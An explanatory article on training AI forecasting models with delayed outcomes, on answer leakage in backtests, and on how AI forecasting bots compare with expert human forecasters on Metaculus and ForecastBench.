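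Suppose a developer asks a model 500 questions every day and every outcome arrives after the same delay. Each question and its outcome give the developer one label to train on, so after the initial wait, 500 labels arrive each day however long the delay is. But longer delays can greatly reduce the number of complete rounds of learning. In one round, the model makes forecasts, the developer learns the outcomes and updates the model, and the updated model makes the next forecasts.

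| Delay | Labels per day after the initial wait | Labels in the first year | Rounds of learning per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 500 | 182,000 | 365 |
| 1 week | 500 | 179,000 | 52 |
| 30 days | 500 | 167,500 | 12 |
| 6 months | 500 | about 91,000 | 2 |
| 5 years | 500 | 0 | 0.2 |

Once outcomes start arriving, delay therefore reduces the number of labels only slightly, but it greatly reduces the number of rounds. The strict reading of the feedback-loop account depends on the number of rounds (the last column), while the data-abundance account depends on the number of labels.

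If outcomes take six months to arrive, a developer could still update the model every day with the latest ones, but would be using them to score answers the model gave about 180 updates earlier. Those answers may include mistakes the model no longer makes, and won't include any it has started making since.

Experiments on mathematical and other reasoning problems suggest that this matters. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) reports that early learning slows when there is a larger lag between the model that produced an attempt and the model being updated. In *GAC* (2026), ordinary training collapsed when the lag reached 32 updates. The paper's corrected method remained stable, and one model trained with a lag of 16 updates scored 53.7%, compared with 53.8% when trained without a lag. A computer can check the answers to such problems immediately, so the harm came from the age of the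 attempts, not from waiting for outcomes.

Replay can let a developer train only on attempts by the current model, even if the outcome took six months to arrive. The developer stores the question and the information available when it was asked, and the current model answers it once the outcome is known. Replay is harder to use when a model searches the live web, as in FutureWorld, because by then the web contains the answer.

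The model would still be learning from questions asked at least six months ago, which matters if the world has changed since. Mathematicians study a simplified version of this problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options and finds out later how each choice turned out. They measure its regret, which is how much worse it does than if it had always chosen the best single option. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) showed that delay adds to regret when the results follow fixed probabilities but multiplies it when an opponent can choose the results.

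According to *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025), the performance lost to delay under fixed probabilities depends on how many results are outstanding and does not grow with the length of the learning period, but it does grow when an opponent chooses the outcomes. Real events fall somewhere between these two cases. A long delay should mostly hurt the learner at the start if the patterns are stable, as with the 5,000 patients missing from the hospital's five-year records, but it may keep reducing performance if the patterns keep changing.

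### Training the search as well

In the experiment by Turtel and colleagues, the predictor learned to turn a given set of articles into a probability, but not to find the articles. A human forecaster does both. FutureWorld trains a model to do both, but it has to wait for real events to happen. Training both skills on past events would require an archive that the model can search as it stood on the date of the forecast.

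*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has models forecast events that have already resolved, using 18.8 million dated news articles and 1,568 events from the prediction market Polymarket. For each forecast, a model can search and read only the articles published by the forecast date. The same model can repeat the exercise, and a model released later can attempt it under the same conditions, which is impossible with a live forecast.

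Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, used this archive to train GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters. The model searched, read, optionally ran calculations, and gave a probability for each possible outcome. It did this on several dates before each event was settled, and each forecast was scored against the eventual outcome, so 1,028 events produced 3,965 forecasting tasks. The tasks are not all independent, since a fluke result affects the scores of every forecast of that event.

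The Brier score on later events fell from 0.731 to 0.626. These scores look high because many questions had more than two possible outcomes and the researchers added up the squared errors for all of a question's outcomes. A forecast that gave every outcome an equal chance would have scored 0.771.

To test whether using several dates helped, the researchers trained another version on the same events with only one date for each, and it reached 0.668. Using several dates helped most for forecasts made more than 14 days before the event was settled, with an advantage of 0.072, and least for those made within three days, with an advantage of 0.017. Recorded outcomes therefore remained useful for the longer waits in this test, although earlier forecasts may also have had more room to improve.

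Ye and colleagues also tested how much of the improvement came from better searching and how much from better judgement. They saved the articles that the model had found before and after training, then gave both sets to models that could not search. Every model forecast slightly better, by 0.011 to 0.016, with the articles found after training. When the trained and untrained versions read the same articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06. In this experiment, better searching accounted for roughly a fifth of the improvement, and better use of the evidence for most of the rest.

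### Problems caused by noise

Some training problems that look like effects of delay are caused by chance. Many developers train models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several answers to the same question. The standard version subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of their spread. This division can do serious damage when outcomes depend on chance.

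In the group of four answers, the standard deviation of the scores is 0.357 if the event happens and 0.459 if it does not. Dividing by these numbers enlarges the advantages about 2.8 times if the event happens but about 2.2 times if it does not, which gives too much weight to the cases in which it happens. If the true chance is 60%, this division changes the average advantage of the 80% answer from −0.025 to +0.106, so training encourages an overconfident answer that it should discourage. A formula that Ye and colleagues derive implies that a model that gave these four answers equally often would learn as if the true chance were about 66%.

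Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed that the error reinforces itself, because the imbalance grows as the model becomes more confident. They first invented questions in 20 categories, each with its own fixed chance of a yes. With the division, a simple model ended up giving 1%, the lowest probability allowed, to every category with a chance below 50%, and 99%, the highest allowed, to every category above it. Its average calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division.

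They then trained a language model to predict whether altering a gene would strongly affect a given feature of a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. The proportion of correct yes-or-no predictions hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

All the outcomes in both experiments were available before training began, so delay played no part. A developer who used the standard method on one-year forecasts could easily get an overconfident model and mistakenly blame the delay. Leaving out the division fixes this, and the Turtel, Chandak and Mantic teams all did so. Ye and colleagues found that including the division made AlphaBet's probabilities worse, but its choice of the most likely outcome stayed about as accurate.

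Luck can also make learning erratic even when the method is sound. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested this with school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One model learned from the correct answers. For another, Levy randomly replaced each answer with 0 or 100, using the correct answer as the percentage chance of 100. An answer of 60, for example, had a 60% chance of becoming 100 and a 40% chance of becoming 0.

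Levy ran the noisy version twice with different random draws. In one run the model learned almost as well as it did from the correct answers, but in the other it did little better than a model that got feedback only on the format of its answers. Two runs with a small model can't show how often such failures happen, but they show that chance alone can remove most of the benefit of training on instant feedback.

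### Training without the outcome

Developers can also avoid the wait by scoring a model against something other than the outcome. Levy used the current market price for 512 heavily traded questions on Polymarket. If shares that pay a dollar when an event happens cost 30 cents, traders are giving it a chance of about 30%. A price is available immediately and is less noisy than a single yes-or-no outcome. Levy's model, with only 1.5 billion parameters, came closer to the market's probabilities than Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but this comparison doesn't measure how well either model predicted events.

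Lee and colleagues point out that it would be hard to make a model more accurate than the market by training it only on market prices. They suggest using prices where similar events are rare and outcomes where they are common, because luck in individual outcomes averages out over many cases while any error in market prices remains. They also propose scoring a forecast against a later price, before the event is settled. If a December forecast puts the chance of a rocket launch at 50% and the market price puts it at 95% in February, the developer already has strong evidence about the outcome. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) applies a related idea without market prices. A model answers the same open question again as new evidence appears, and the differences between its successive attempts provide the feedback.

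A more radical approach is to grade the reasoning and ignore the outcome. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 attempts by advanced models at 30 Polymarket questions. Attempts with errors in reasoning or use of evidence were correct about as often as attempts without them, so rewarding correct predictions would often have reinforced bad reasoning.

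Chai and colleagues instead had another language model, which was not given the outcome, grade each stage of the research. It checked whether the searches were well aimed, the sources reliable and the probabilities justified by the evidence, and it gave the lowest possible reward for serious faults such as invented facts. On 229 resolved questions from ForecastBench, this training improved the Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151 with one method and to 0.176 with another. Because the two methods gave such different results, it is hard to say how much of the better result was due to the grading.

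This kind of grading would be as quick for a forecast about 2040 as for one about next week. But the evidence that it improves accuracy comes from questions whose outcomes were known by September 2026. Testing whether the same grades also identify good forecasts about 2040 would still require waiting for the outcomes.

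## Why past cases are an imperfect substitute for future ones

Replaying past cases requires questions from after a language model's knowledge cutoff, and the longer outcomes take to arrive, the fewer of those questions have been resolved. Old cases can also mislead if the world has changed since. Delay can therefore still matter even when training involves no waiting.

### The usable window

A past question is a fair test of a model only if it dates from after the model's knowledge cutoff and its outcome is known by today. The usable window for such questions is therefore the time since the cutoff minus the time a question takes to resolve. If the cutoff was 12 months ago, questions that take one month to resolve can come from the first 11 of those months, and questions that take six months can come from the first six. Questions that take a year have no usable window.

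The window of usable past questions is even shorter for the newest models. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, lists the cutoffs of the models it tested on past questions in mid-2026. The table shows the windows for three of them as of early December 2026, counted from the end of each model's cutoff month.

| Model | Cutoff | One-month questions | Six-month questions | One-year questions |
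|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 5 months | none | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 6 months | 1 month | none |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | June 2025 (estimated) | 16 months | 11 months | 5 months |

Comparing all three on the same questions requires using the shortest window. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that windows were shrinking because developers were releasing models sooner after their cutoffs and replacing them faster. They also recommend leaving a margin of a few months, since stated cutoffs are unreliable. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that month. It may have guessed, since the press was already discussing in October the possibility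 of a visit. A two-month margin would cut the windows in the 12-month example to nine and four months.

Even among questions short enough to fit within a test period, the shorter ones are more likely to be included. Ye and colleagues tested models on events that opened and closed within a single three-month period. A one-month question could open anytime in the first two months of that period, but a ten-week question could open only in about the first three weeks.

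A short window also contains few independent events. Many questions about American politics in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 election, so a model that had assumed the right winner would have looked skilled on all of them. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a series of coin flips. A hidden fair coin first decides whether every flip in the series has a two-thirds chance of heads or every flip has a two-thirds chance of tails. A forecaster who always says 67% heads gets an average log score of −0.64 in the first case and −0.87 in the second. One who always says 50%, the correct probability without knowing the hidden coin's result, gets −0.69 either way. Over a long series, the forecaster who says 67% therefore has about an even chance of beating the one who says 50%, and adding more flips does not change this. Testing over several separate periods would help, but a narrow window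 rarely has room for them.

### Trying to widen the window

The easiest solution would be to tell a model to ignore everything it knows from after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, testing nine models on Metaculus questions. Without the instruction, the models did much better on questions resolved before their cutoffs than on later ones. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of this gap.

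The later questions may have been harder, but that can't explain everything. On the same questions from late 2024, a DeepSeek model with a later cutoff had a better Brier score (0.136) than GPT-5.1 (0.204), whose cutoff was September 2024. On questions after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 was slightly better. Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably show whether it used knowledge of later events. Models trained specifically for reasoning had the larger remaining gaps, although almost none of their written reasoning mentioned later events.

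Developers can use older, weaker models or train new ones using only text from before a chosen date. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve such models, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. The oldest has a window of almost three years even for ten-year questions. But these models have only 1.3 billion parameters, and the ones with published results scored 23% to 24% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice academic test on which guessing would average 25%.

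Larger dated models do better. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained models with 4 billion parameters. The latest averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and comprehension, against 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, a Google model of similar size with no date restriction. Kelly and colleagues attribute the gap largely to scale. For much earlier cutoffs, the quality of the text is also a problem. *Introducing talkie* describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931, all of which had to be transcribed from paper. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, text from standard transcription software gave only 30% of the performance of human transcriptions. A dated model could build up a long forecasting record, but that record would be weak evidence about the much stronger models that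 people now use.

### How answers leak

Even when every question comes after the cutoff, a question's presence in a test can reveal later information that gives away the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model could deduce from a 2025 test date that the answer was no, because nobody could yet have confirmed a yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset had this kind of flaw, and at least 10% in another.

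The remedy is to use a question only once its deadline has passed. A question about whether something will happen before 2036 then cannot be used until 2036, even if the event happens next week. The delay in the window calculation must therefore be measured to the deadline, not to the day the answer becomes known.

Questions written from news articles have a related flaw, because the news mostly reports things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on such questions without giving it any news. It answered up to 80% of new four-option questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, but only 55% of yes-or-no questions that people had written for Metaculus. Turtel and colleagues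 trained their model on generated questions but tested it on Metaculus ones, so its improvement probably didn't come only from learning such shortcuts.

Search engines are another source of leakage. Paleka and colleagues searched for the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October, and allowed only results from before that month. They found a page dated 14 January that mentioned the prize. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that Google's date filter let through at least one page that gave the answer for 41% of 393 past questions, and DuckDuckGo's did so for 55% of 389. Some publishers had updated old pages, and others showed links to new articles beside old ones.

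When a model forecasts past questions, its web searches can reveal the answers. El Lahib and colleagues tested a model on 93 questions whose answers Google had revealed. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.242 with only leak-free pages and 0.108 with pages containing strong clues or the answer. The average effect over all questions would be smaller, since they chose these 93 because the answers had leaked. Older questions leaked more, with later information in about 46% of the pages Google returned for 2021 questions and 27% for 2025 questions. Past questions with long delays are necessarily old, so in tests of delay that rely on such searches, leakage may make long-range forecasts look better than they are and hide a real loss of accuracy.

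Saved copies of web pages remove most of this problem. FutureSearch lets its models read only stored pages, but a present-day search engine still ranks them, and the ranking can reveal later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, pages about American politics ranked near the top, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

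Models can also copy human forecasts. For example, people began betting in May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that finds the betting price can match the crowd without any forecasting skill. The same problem affects the market questions in ForecastBench. Asking live questions does not solve it, because the price is available before the outcome is known. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every model the price and measuring how much the model's forecast improves on it.

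Leakage can also occur between questions during training. A model that has just learned who won an election can easily answer the next question if it asks who will win the primaries that came before it. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but the model then practises forecasting only a short way beyond the latest events it has learned about. The order made no notable difference in the experiment by Chandak and colleagues, so this leakage probably did little harm there.

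### Measuring the effect on scores

Finance researchers call it look-ahead bias when a test on past data uses later information. They can measure it directly with models trained only on text up to a given date. Yan and colleagues had such models rate some 61,000 news headlines as good or bad for a company's shares, then compared the ratings with the next day's returns. When each year's headlines were rated by a model with a cutoff in the previous year, a rating one standard deviation more favourable was associated with a return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the difference in return was 0.330 points, about a sixth larger. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) found only a modest bias in a similar test and concluded that its size depends on the model and the use.

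The largest models have no dated versions, so researchers usually compare their scores on questions from before and after the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026) showed in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models on questions resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models could not have memorised the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 on the Brier scale, after allowing for how well human forecasters had done. For comparison, the training by Turtel and colleagues improved their model's score by 0.068.

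The cause was recency, since a model has more relevant knowledge about the weeks after its cutoff than about events a year later. When Zhang and Stadie tested all five models on questions from the same few months, the largest gap was only 0.017.

Scores alone provably can't separate leakage (memorised outcomes) from recency (the benefit of recent knowledge), so a researcher needs another reference. One is the model's cutoff. Memorised outcomes stop there, while the benefit of recent knowledge fades gradually, so a sudden loss of accuracy at the cutoff suggests leakage. The other is a second model that cannot have seen any of the outcomes. If both models lose the same amount of accuracy over time, recency can explain the loss. Any extra loss in the tested model is the estimate of leakage.

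To check these methods, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on text that differed only in whether invented news stories about 988 past questions included the outcomes. A single story with the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 copies of the story improved it by 0.063.

Even a partial memory of an outcome can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose that, without any memory, a model would give a 30% chance to an event that then happened, for a Brier score of 0.49. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 65%, the score falls to about 0.12. This drop is three-quarters of the improvement the model would get from knowing the answer. Leakage can therefore distort scores most on surprising events, because those forecasts have the most error to remove.

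Zhang and Stadie then compared five current models with GPT-5, whose cutoff came before all the questions. The table shows how much better each model did on questions resolved before July 2025 than on later ones.

| Model | Gap before adjustment | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.060 | 0.020 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.039 | 0.000 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.024 | −0.016 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.009 | −0.031 |
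| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.006 | −0.034 |

Each gap falls by about 0.04 because GPT-5 also did about that much better on the earlier questions. None of the adjusted gaps is significantly above zero. But the tests could easily have missed leakage smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10 and could not detect leakage that affected both periods equally.

One model, GPT-5.5, did show signs of leakage. Its advantage over live forecasts by related OpenAI models dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, although only 60 of the questions came from before that date. In the experiment with the invented stories, the drop at the cutoff was about twice the true average effect of leakage, so 0.078 probably overstates how much leakage improved GPT-5.5's score.

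### When the world changes

Even a record with no leakage describes the world as it was. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) compared a model trained once on old news with one they kept updating. On later news, the old model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 30% higher. They also tried to anticipate future changes by averaging past versions of a model or extrapolating from how it had been changing. No method consistently beat using the latest version.

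More data does not help if most of it is out of date. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes tests of language models on medical questions whose accepted answers had changed as new evidence appeared. The models often gave the old answer because the older literature dominated their training text. This result counts against a simple version of the data-abundance account, in which every old article is another useful example.

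Replaying past cases cannot remove the effect of delay on long-range forecasting. A developer training a model on one-week forecasts can use questions from last week. For five-year forecasts made in December 2026, the newest complete cases began in December 2021, and the forecasts are about 2031. If the underlying patterns change every few years, even a very large record of past cases may be a poor guide.

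Past cases seem to be an acceptable substitute for future ones over a few months. Ye and colleagues trained models on events that ended before March 2026, and the training still improved their forecasts of events from the following three months. That result offers little reassurance that past cases would remain as useful after five years of change.

### Which claims need live questions

Past questions are good enough to test whether training has improved a model, as long as they come after the training questions. The versions before and after training have the same original cutoff, so most leakage from pretraining should affect them equally. Past questions also work for ranking different models if every question comes after the latest cutoff and all the models search the same saved pages. Even then, a model with a later cutoff may have an advantage. FutureSearch found no sign that Claude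 Opus 5 had memorised outcomes, but could not rule out that the model's fresher knowledge of early 2026 had helped it.

Live questions are needed to test whether AI forecasts as well as human experts, because the experts had no access to later information and even a small leak of it to the AI could hide a narrow gap in accuracy. They are also needed to test how well the newest models forecast a year or more ahead. The first fair one-year questions for Claude Opus 5 date from June 2026 and will be resolved in June 2027, by which time Anthropic will probably have released several better models. Delay therefore slows the measurement of AI's long-range forecasting, even if it does not slow progress. The best direct evidence on forecasts made a given number of years ahead will always come from models at least that many years old.

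## How AI forecasters have done against expert humans

In mid-2025, the best AI forecasting systems were clearly less accurate than expert humans. A year later, the researchers running the two main live tests no longer found a clear difference in accuracy. In one test, the forecasting platform Metaculus has AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same questions at the same time. In the other, ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters who answered an earlier set of questions in 2024. Both tests use questions about events that haven't happened yet, which avoids most of the leakage that affects tests on past questions.

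### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus calls the AI entrants bots. Most are programs that have one or more language models search the news and make several forecasts, which the program then combines. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast events such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. Ten Pro forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their records on the platform, also answered 99 of the 297 scored questions. Metaculus hid their forecasts so that bots couldn't copy them, but the Pros could see and discuss one another's.

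Metaculus mainly compares a team of ten bots with the team of ten Pros. It picks the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer, because picking them on the shared questions would favour bots that were lucky on those. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

The head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the Pros gave it. For example, when the bots give an event a 60% chance and the Pros give it 70%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.70) = −15 if it happens and 100 × ln(0.40/0.30) = +29 if it doesn't. The bots would average −20 if they always gave the actual outcome 82% as much probability as the Pros did.

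| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, relative to the Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 89% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 91% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 84% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 99% |
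| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 99.7% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer score and a p-value of 0.935, from which the score's interval is calculated. If the two teams were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time.

Metaculus found no clear trend in the gap between the bots and the Pros over the first four seasons, although the language models behind the bots were improving. The intervals are wide enough that the true gap could have been about 15 points throughout. The bots' improvement against the Pros between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, which is much too large to be luck. Metaculus published no comparison with Pros for the months in between, so the bots may have caught up gradually or suddenly.

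The teams nearly tied in spring. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The scores may also have been closer because the questions were easier. When the answer is fairly obvious, both teams give it a high probability, so their scores differ little.

Individual Pros did better against individual bots than the team scores suggest. In spring, Pros took nine of the top ten places on the shared questions. In summer they took six, including the top four. But each Pro had seen the other Pros' forecasts, so a Pro's individual score partly reflects the group's work. Metaculus also ranks entrants by total score, which penalises those who miss questions. The bot Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 spring questions and came 15th. By average score it would have come fifth, although with a wide margin of error.

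Combining bots helps only if the bots are good. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the Pro team, worse than the team of ten. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, according to Wilson. The near-parity therefore applies to a small group of the best systems, and a bot picked at random would probably forecast much worse.

The Metaculus Cup is a more public contest in which people and bots compete as individuals on about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten reported that humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot from Preseen, a company, came third. By 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, described the Cups as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. A year earlier, he had argued that language models could not compete with the best human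 forecasters. He has since changed his mind and now works with Preseen.

Rankings in the Cup can be misleading because many people answer only a few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group. Luck also matters a great deal. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were still there when Astral Codex Ten checked the summer standings, and Preseen-Chestnut had dropped to 40th.

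### ForecastBench

ForecastBench has two kinds of question. A program generates dataset questions, such as the one about the temperature at Abbeville, by filling in templates with time series on weather, share prices, economic statistics, armed conflicts and other subjects. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and are often about one-off events. Each round has 250 of each kind. For market questions, entrants see the market's estimate from ten days before the forecasts are due. The benchmark treats this estimate as a price even when it comes from a platform where nobody bets.

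Thirty-nine superforecasters made forecasts only once, in July 2024, and the benchmark uses the median of their answers. Because newer AI systems answer different questions, the Forecasting Research Institute adjusts every Brier score for how hard the questions were. On market questions, it subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. A forecaster who matched that price would score zero, and one who beat it would score below zero.

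In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, contrasted two predictions of when AI would match top human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one to two. Superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017 in January 2026, according to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds. The best AI score had improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in a year, so the remaining gap equalled about 13 months of progress at that rate.

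Bastani and colleagues extended the trends and predicted that AI would match the superforecasters on dataset questions in June 2026 and on market questions in August. AI did so slightly sooner on both. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, a system from the company Cassi was also ahead of them on market questions, the first AI system to rank higher there.

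The superforecasters still ranked first in July on the two kinds of question combined, but their lead over Cassi's system could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Their leads over systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were larger but also not statistically significant (p-values of about 0.15). The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better. On a preliminary ranking based only on dataset questions, 17 AI entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

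Superforecasters had expected to stay ahead of AI for longer. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, their median prediction was that AI would beat their ForecastBench score by 2028. The median prediction was 2030 among experts and 2033 among members of the public.

### An old human benchmark

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim that AI has matched them. Its main objection, in *Not So Fast*, is that AI systems keep improving while the human score dates from a single exercise in 2024. In that exercise, the superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally discuss questions in teams, and experiments have found that teams do better than individuals.

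The Metaculus results address much of this, because the Pros there make new forecasts each season and can discuss them, and the bots have almost caught up with them too. In July, Good Judgment cited the Pros' large lead at Metaculus as evidence against parity, before Wilson (2026) published the spring results in September in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post made the opposite complaint, that the comparison is unfair to AI because it sets a crowd's median forecast against a single system's. The median is usually more accurate than most of the crowd's members. This is less of a problem for systems like Cassi's, which combine several models.

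A new superforecaster round would remove the need to compare scores from different years. The Forecasting Research Institute promised one for the fall of 2026 but doesn't appear to have published results by early December. The new results may be harder to interpret than the old ones because, according to de Neufville, top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If superforecasters do better in 2026 than in 2024, some of the improvement may come from AI.

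Another objection is that AI gets many attempts. New systems enter ForecastBench every two weeks, and one superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* pointed out that eventually one would beat the human score by chance. With hundreds of entries, the top one has almost certainly had some luck. But one lucky entry can't explain both Cassi's joint second place in January and the systems from two other developers that were close to the superforecasters by July.

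### Leaning on market prices

Good Judgment also objects that AI systems may be copying the prices they see on market questions. It notes that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Cassi's system uses prices openly. If its forecast is far from the market's, a language model reviews the forecast and can change it. This step improved an earlier version's overall Brier score by nearly 0.01.

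*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how well a forecaster would score by copying, using the Brier Index, where higher is better. To get a market score on this scale, the benchmark adds the average squared error of the market price, 0.0769 in August, to the adjusted Brier score, then subtracts the square root of the sum from 1. The superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173, so their index was 1 − √0.0596, or 75.6%.

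| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5% |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1% |
| Anyone who copied the price they were shown | 70.9% |
| Anyone who copied the price on the due date | 72.3% |
| Superforecasters | 75.6% |
| Cassi's system | 76.6% |

Most of the test models' apparent skill on these questions therefore came from the price. When they weren't given it, they did little better than answering 50% every time. Even when they had it, they would have scored better by copying it. About three-quarters of the leaderboard entries did no better than copying the price would have.

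Cassi's system and the superforecasters both did better than they would have by copying the market price, so copying doesn't explain why they performed equally well. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one of them wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right." But giving everyone the same good estimate makes their forecasts more alike, so their equal performance is weaker evidence of equal judgement than it would be if they hadn't seen a price.

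Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price on the due date, which was slightly more accurate than the price entrants saw. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Without that correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters were both significantly better. Dominus considers it fair to omit the correction for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That argument is good for the superforecasters but weaker for Cassi's system, which people were discussing because it had come top on many of the same questions.

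Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is also far from certain. Its adjusted score was −0.0220, with a 95% interval of −0.0403 to −0.0055, which overlaps most of the superforecasters' interval of −0.0354 to −0.0016.

Comparing index values from different months is misleading. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters ahead on market questions by 80.3% to 75.8%. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6%, although their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed. The drop came from the benchmark's newer questions, on which market prices had been less accurate. These questions lower everyone's index on a given day, so they do not affect who is ahead.

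Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. The AI system did about as well as the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market-based estimates. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was for a time below 90%. The cut happened, so the superforecasters scored best. But the Federal Reserve makes only eight scheduled rate decisions a year, and a forecaster who gives 100% forecasts will score best until one of them is wrong.

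### Few questions and short waits

These tests have too few questions to establish that people and AI are equally accurate. In spring 2026, the bots' score on a typical Metaculus question differed from their average by about 18 points. If the Pros' true lead is 1.25 points, Metaculus would need about 840 questions for the lead to reach twice its standard error, but it had 99. The superforecasters' score on ForecastBench's market questions is based on only 57 resolved questions.

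These numbers are still large enough to rule out a big gap. The spring interval excludes a Pro lead of more than about five points, whereas the lead a year earlier was 20 points. This suggests that the best bots are now close to the Pros, and may be slightly worse or slightly better.

A more serious limitation is that most of the questions resolve soon after they are asked. Metaculus's spring questions were all about events that would be settled between January and May. ForecastBench also asks about more distant events, but their outcomes take longer to reach the leaderboard. Of the 90 market questions that the superforecasters answered in July 2024, 33 were still unresolved two years later. The Cassi entry that Dominus tested dates from May 2026, so by August its score could include only questions that had resolved within about three months. The difficulty adjustment accounts for how well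 the market did on each question, but it can't show how Cassi's system will do on questions that are still open.

Neither Metaculus nor the Forecasting Research Institute can answer this objection until more time passes. Good Judgment welcomes Metaculus's regular use of new human forecasts but adds that such short-term questions limit the conclusions. The evidence that AI forecasters match expert humans therefore mostly concerns questions that resolve within a few months, and it does not show how well they forecast events in 2030.

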